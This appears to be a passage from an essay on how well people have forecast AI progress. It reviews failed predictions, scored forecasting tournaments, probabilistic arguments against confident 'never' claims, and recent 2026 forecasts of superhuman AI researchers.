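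Confident promises have failed as well. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was a distinguished scientist in his late forties, so his forecast counts against the half of Clarke's law which holds that such scientists are almost certainly right when they call something possible, at least if the date is part of the claim. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 forecasts about AI and automation made since 1950, and all but one gave a date that was too early. But this list has the opposite bias, because it includes only failed forecasts with deadlines, and people usually attach deadlines to promises rather than denials.

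### Forecasts that somebody scored

A fair test starts with forecasts that someone chose before knowing the results. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel check the list in 2002. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, so even these careful forecasters were too optimistic overall. They did much better in computing and communications, where about 80% had arrived on time.

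In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions contradicted each other, and most commonly put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. The paper's claim that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, which people still repeat, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Rodney Brooks, for example, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error.

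When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who made them, 54% of those from people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of those from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. The groups are small, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so the difference may not come from better knowledge. The comparison also measures how much people agreed rather than how accurate they were.

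The Forecasting Research Institute has measured accuracy. In 2022 it brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others "superforecasters", who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

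| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 attempts, so a forecast of 2.3% is not a "never". But it was a bad forecast by any usual measure. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, the 2.3% forecast scores (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 and the 8.6% forecast scores about 0.84.

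If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists' figures. But they were not independent, because a single period of rapid progress in language models raised every score, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the specialists' was 60 times too high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group had expected. So a general habit of doubting new technology can't explain their mistake about AI.

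Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median forecast of the whole group improved accuracy a great deal, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

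The tournament can't yet show whether the people who forecast the next few years best also have the best judgement about the distant future, because short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument left both sides roughly where they had started, despite rewards for sharing their best arguments.

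AI forecasters have therefore erred in both directions, with Simon expecting far too much progress over the following twenty years and the superforecasters far too little over the following three. We can't tell from these errors how much to correct a new forecast, or how often predictions of "never" fail.

### What the denials rested on

The reason someone gave for saying "never" is a better guide to whether the prediction will hold than the number of past failures. The predictions that held best were based on a theorem or a well-tested law, as with squaring the circle and perpetual motion. Many that failed were made because nobody yet saw how to do the thing.

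Citing a law isn't enough, though, because several of the failed denials did that too. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton argued that no explosive could send anything to the Moon. A gram of matter needs about 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, he wrote, and a gram of nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500. But as Clarke points out, only the payload has to escape, so ten or eleven grams of fuel could in principle supply enough energy for one gram of payload. Bickerton's argument ruled out only an explosive that had to lift itself all the way, just as Newcomb's ruled out only an enlarged copy of a small flying machine. By contrast, the law of conservation of energy, like the proof about matrix multiplication, covers designs that nobody has thought of yet.

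People can apply a universal law and still reach the wrong conclusion if they don't know all the possibilities. Clarke imagines telling a physicist in 1890 that two lumps of metal, brought together suddenly, would release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. The physicist would have replied that energy has to come from somewhere, and that no known source was nearly large enough. He would have been right that the energy needed a source, but that source was the nucleus, which nobody had discovered yet.

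Some predictions of "never" made without a proof have also turned out to be right. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for squaring the circle and for perpetual motion. This was more than a century before Lindemann proved that the circle cannot be squared, and decades before physicists established the conservation of energy. The Academy could point to centuries of failed attempts. Newcomb could also point to failed attempts when he argued against flying machines, but he was wrong.

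One difference is that birds fly. Newcomb called the bird "the only ray of hope" for landing safely, but he thought no machine could match the flexibility of a wing. There were similar hints in the other two cases. Fraunhofer had seen lines in starlight before Comte wrote, and people knew that radium released enormous amounts of energy long before Rutherford spoke. But nobody had seen a wheel turn forever without a source of energy. This is a rough test, because such hints are much easier to recognise afterwards, but it separates Newcomb's denial from the Academy's better than the number of failed attempts does.

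By this test, the claim that no machine will ever match human intelligence resembles Newcomb's, because brains already do what machines supposedly can't. The claim that nothing will ever far exceed people at nearly every mental task is harder to classify, because no known law supports it but no example in nature contradicts it.

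## How sure can anyone be that something will never happen?

When no theorem or law of nature settles a question, people can still say how likely they think each answer is. Someone who says machines will never far exceed people is giving that outcome a probability very close to zero, for every method, every builder and all of the future.

### What "never" has to cover

Suppose there are five ways that someone might build a superintelligence, each with a 10% chance of working. A sceptic who says that one particular way will fail is 90% likely to be right. But if the five are independent, the chance that they all fail is only 0.9^5, or 59%. Real approaches are not independent, since one obstacle could block several of them, and a proof covering every method would make their number irrelevant. Without such a proof, each additional method makes it harder to defend the claim that superintelligence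 will never be built.

Small chances also add up over time. If there is a 2% chance in each decade that someone succeeds, a sceptic is 98% likely to be right about the next ten years. Over a century the chance of success is about 18%, and over a thousand years about 87%. A sceptic could answer that the chance will shrink, perhaps because researchers run out of ideas or governments ban the work. If it started at 2% and halved every decade, the total would never exceed 4%. But the sceptic would then have to justify the decline as well as the low starting figure.

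### A claim with a date on it

The claim that AGI won't arrive by 2032 is much easier to defend than the claim that it never will. In October 2025, a critic of AI forecasts argued online that the chance of AGI by 2032 was well below 0.1%, lower than Green Party candidate Jill Stein's chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. The critic argued that language models fail on unfamiliar problems, that making them larger was bringing smaller gains, and that no collection of data could teach them to use computers as the internet had taught them to write. The critic expected a better kind of AI eventually, but thought nobody was likely to turn a newly published idea into a working AGI in seven years.

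One person who replied also doubted that language models would become AGI, but objected to being 99.9% sure and would have accepted "less than 20%". In 2018 the approach behind today's language models was known from a few little-noticed papers, and seven years later the models were solving olympiad problems. The critic pointed to slower cases, such as the four decades between an early form of the standard method for training neural networks and its breakthrough in image recognition, and added that nobody really knows how to estimate such times. If that is true, nobody can be 99.9% sure that a new idea will take more than seven years to develop.

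The critic also claimed to be more than 95% confident in the estimate, which leaves up to a 5% chance that it was wrong. If that chance was 5%, the overall chance of AGI stays below 0.1% only if AGI's chance averages less than 2% in the cases where the estimate is wrong. That is very low, given that the critic's reasoning has failed in those cases.

One of the critic's reasons has since become weaker. The critic said a model would count as having a novel idea if it could read the mathematical literature and produce new proofs, and models have now produced proofs that nobody had written. AGI may still not arrive by 2032, but anyone who relied on that reason should now raise their estimate of the chance that it will.

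### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of doubt. Let *X* be the event in question and *A* the statement that the argument about it is sound. Writing P(*X*|*A*) for the probability of *X* if *A* is true:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

In their example, a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, because the calculation can't include the possibility that it is mistaken. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

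Serious flaws in published papers are not rare. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A paper can also be wrong without being retracted.

If a sound argument shows that superintelligence is impossible, P(*X*|*A*) is zero and only the second half of the formula remains. Suppose the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and superintelligence would have a 50% chance without it. The overall chance is then 0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. To get below 1%, someone would have to be more than 98% sure of the argument. Other starting points give very different results:

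| Chance of superintelligence if the argument is unsound | Overall chance if the argument is 90% likely to be sound | Overall chance if it is 99% likely to be sound | Confidence in the argument needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.9% | more than 98.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% | more than 98% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | more than 90% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | more than 50% |

The formula doesn't determine which row to use. A person who thought superintelligence very unlikely to begin with needs only a fairly good argument to reach 1%, while a person who thought it nearly certain needs an excellent one. Finding a flaw in the argument only returns the probability to whatever the other evidence supports, and doesn't show that superintelligence will happen.

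Ord and colleagues also divide soundness into three parts: an adequate theory, a model that fits the case, and correct calculations. In Landgrebe and Smith's argument that no machine will ever achieve AGI, the mathematics is mostly sound, but it is doubtful that it applies to every possible machine. Someone who was 99% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the calculations, and only 50% sure that they applied would give the argument a 49% chance of being sound. If they thought AGI had a 50% chance of being achieved if the argument was unsound, they would still give it about a 25% chance overall.

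A second argument can reduce the doubt only if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 1%. If we again assume a 50% chance of superintelligence when the arguments fail, its overall chance is 0.5%. Landgrebe and Smith's argument and the argument that human behaviour is difficult to learn are not independent, because both would fail as limits on what machines can do if a machine could do people's work without copying people.

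The same formula lowers predictions that are close to certain. An argument might imply a 99.9% chance of superintelligence. If that argument is only 80% likely to be sound, and the chance is 50% if it is unsound, the overall chance is about 90%.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the principle that nobody should assign a probability of exactly zero to anything logically possible, or exactly one to anything that isn't logically certain. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

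The reason for the rule is that no evidence can move a probability of zero. People who follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, update their odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / its probability if the claim is false)

Suppose someone puts the odds of a claim at a million to one against, then sees three independent pieces of evidence, each a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Together they multiply the odds by a billion, which makes them a thousand to one in favour. Someone who started at zero would still be at zero after seeing the same evidence, because zero times a billion is zero. Gilestro calls this position the mimicry trap, in which no performance by a machine could count as evidence.

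But Cromwell's rule is a weak constraint. A sceptic who follows it can't say that superintelligence will certainly never be achieved, but can still say "almost certainly never" and put the chance at one in a trillion.

### What "it can't be ruled out" leaves open

Many things that nobody can rule out never happen. Bertrand Russell's example was a china teapot orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody could prove that it isn't there, but there is no reason to think it is. Or suppose someone gives a 5% chance to each of 1,000 marvels that no one has shown to be impossible. They should expect about 50 to come true. If only one does, an average of 0.1% would have been much closer. So the lack of a refutation doesn't support any particular probability.

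In 2021, a reader asked Scott Alexander why the chance of AGI within about 50 years should be tens of percent rather than "millionths of a percent". Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that neither side had decisive evidence, so he would start from 50-50, which he called the "stupidest possible prior". He would not start there for faster-than-light travel, which physics seems to forbid, or for good slower-than-light starships, which few people are working on. For AI, he thought that trends in computing, expert opinion and prediction markets were all reasons to go above 50%.

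Alexander's starting point depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the options are "AGI by 2100" and "no AGI by 2100", splitting the probability equally gives AGI by 2100 a one-half chance. If they are "by 2050", "between 2050 and 2100" and "not by 2100", it gives a two-thirds chance. Ignorance alone is no reason to choose one division over the other. AGI differs from the teapot because of the evidence he mentions afterwards and the existence of brains, so the argument has to rest on that evidence.

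Another reader complained that believers in AGI would casually tell him that something won't matter in five or ten years because of AI. When he objected, they would answer that even a small chance of disaster is worth studying. He accepted this, but then they went back to talking as if AGI were nearly here. His complaint is fair wherever people do this, because a danger can be worth studying even if it is unlikely.

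There can still be a good case for studying superintelligence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously, and gives the example of the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. An objection known as Pascal's mugging is that this principle would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But this reply works only if those probabilities are reasonable, so somebody still has to defend them. High stakes are a reason to prepare for superintelligence, but they don't make it more likely.

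### Who has to make the case

Anyone who makes a definite claim about the future should give reasons for it, whether the claim is "never" or "it's coming". In a criminal court the prosecution has to prove guilt, and in many countries a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe. These rules put the burden of proof on one side because some mistakes are worse than others, and they don't show which side is more likely to be right. Someone who says "I don't know" doesn't have to argue for either claim, but may still need a rough estimate to decide how to vote, invest or write a law.

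Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". He said that forthcoming models could automate AI research and then improve themselves beyond human ability. He also urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, so even in his view its arrival depends partly on people's choices.

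Someone who predicts superintelligence by a particular year, such as 2027, has to defend four steps. Models must become able to take over AI research. Automated research must then go much faster, without being held up by a shortage of chips or slow experiments. The improvement must extend to work that no program can check, and nobody must stop it. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole prediction would have a 41% chance. The true figures may be higher, but a strong case for the first step alone is not enough.

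Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, made vague experts accountable by having them define the event exactly and give a deadline. A prediction of "never" has no deadline, and neither do many predictions that superintelligence is coming, so nobody can score them. Both sides can solve this by saying what they expect in the next year or two.

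Yudkowsky once questioned a conference panel whose members had said that AGI was a long way off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. He recalls a silence, then a couple of answers that were much more hesitant than the panel's earlier statements about AGI.

### "I don't see how to do it"

Yudkowsky tells that story in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). A fire alarm warns people that there may be a fire and also makes it socially acceptable to leave the building, which people are often slow to do when they see only smoke. He expected no such signal for AGI and thought many researchers would still call it distant shortly before it arrived.

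His explanation is that when experts call a technology distant, they often mean that they don't see how to build it, and this feels much the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction in uranium about a 10% chance, and in 1942 he ran the first one himself. Fermi hadn't ruled it out, and his estimate may have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But if even the people about to succeed couldn't tell how close they were, other people's failure to see a method is weak evidence that a technology is far off.

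Suppose 95% of experts see no way to build a technology when it is fifty years away, and 80% still see none when it is five years away. If the two timelines are equally likely at first, hearing one expert say "I don't see how" raises the probability of the fifty-year timeline only from 50% to 54%.

This reasoning doesn't show that AGI is close. If experts express the same doubts whether a technology is near or far off, those doubts can't be evidence that it is near either. Wright and Fermi also both doubted technologies that did arrive, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often experts see no method because none exists.

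Anders Sandberg, who helped develop the formula for unsound arguments, made a related point in November 2026. Omni's *AI-forskaren* quotes him as warning that by the time an AI incident is too big to ignore, it will probably be too late to intervene. That is a reason not to wait for certainty before acting, whatever the probability.

### What forecasters expect now

The forecasts that drew the most attention in November 2026 came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence.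 They expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress, and give a 35–65% chance that the top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Most of their simple projections of recent trends now show the superhuman researcher arriving between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

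Outsiders can't check much of this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence before publication, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Many forecasters changed their minds after reading the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked from separate data.

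Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly disagrees with the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. According to the introduction to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster progress within a year or two because AI is beginning to automate AI research as it has mathematics.

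These dates have moved both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of 2027 for AGI from late 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By November 2025 he thought AGI would probably not come this decade, as Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. A year later Kokotajlo again expected AI to improve itself rapidly in 2027.

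Larger groups of experts have given later dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer gave a 25% chance by the early 2030s, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, though some researchers gave dates centuries away. Some of these figures deserve little weight because the survey's answers were inconsistent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%. A machine that can do every task can also do that job, so this chance should have been at least as high as the 25% given for every task.

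*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a panel's answers to long-term questions about AI. For one milestone, superforecasters gave an 80% chance that it would occur and a median year of 2047 if it did. The experts' median year was 2050. Both years assume that the milestone occurs, so the superforecasters' figures imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2047. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and reports that both groups recently expected AI to advance too slowly, superforecasters by a wider margin than experts.

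A forecast with an early median can also be very uncertain. In January 2023, the forecasters at Samotsvety (2023) on average gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2041, but a 90% chance only by 2164.

Much of the disagreement is about whether current methods will keep working. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), most forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and the later dates come mainly from people who expect those methods to fail.

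Naam found AI much less capable in real work than on METR's tests, and so doubts the early dates. From June to October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. This is a strong objection to using those trends to forecast 2027. But the systems are still finishing longer real tasks over time, so it is only a weak objection to superintelligence arriving later.

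Gary Marcus called the *AI 2027* story "conceivable" but said that the future was vastly more likely to go some other way. He is right about any story so detailed. If it contained ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance of all ten would be only 11%. But AGI could still arrive early through a different series of events, so Marcus needs a separate argument against that. He argues that language models are too unreliable to get there. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, written in early 2026, he still held that predictions of imminent AGI were wrong. Like Naam, he forecasts that AGI won't arrive soon, while Landgrebe and Smith are among the few who still say it never will.
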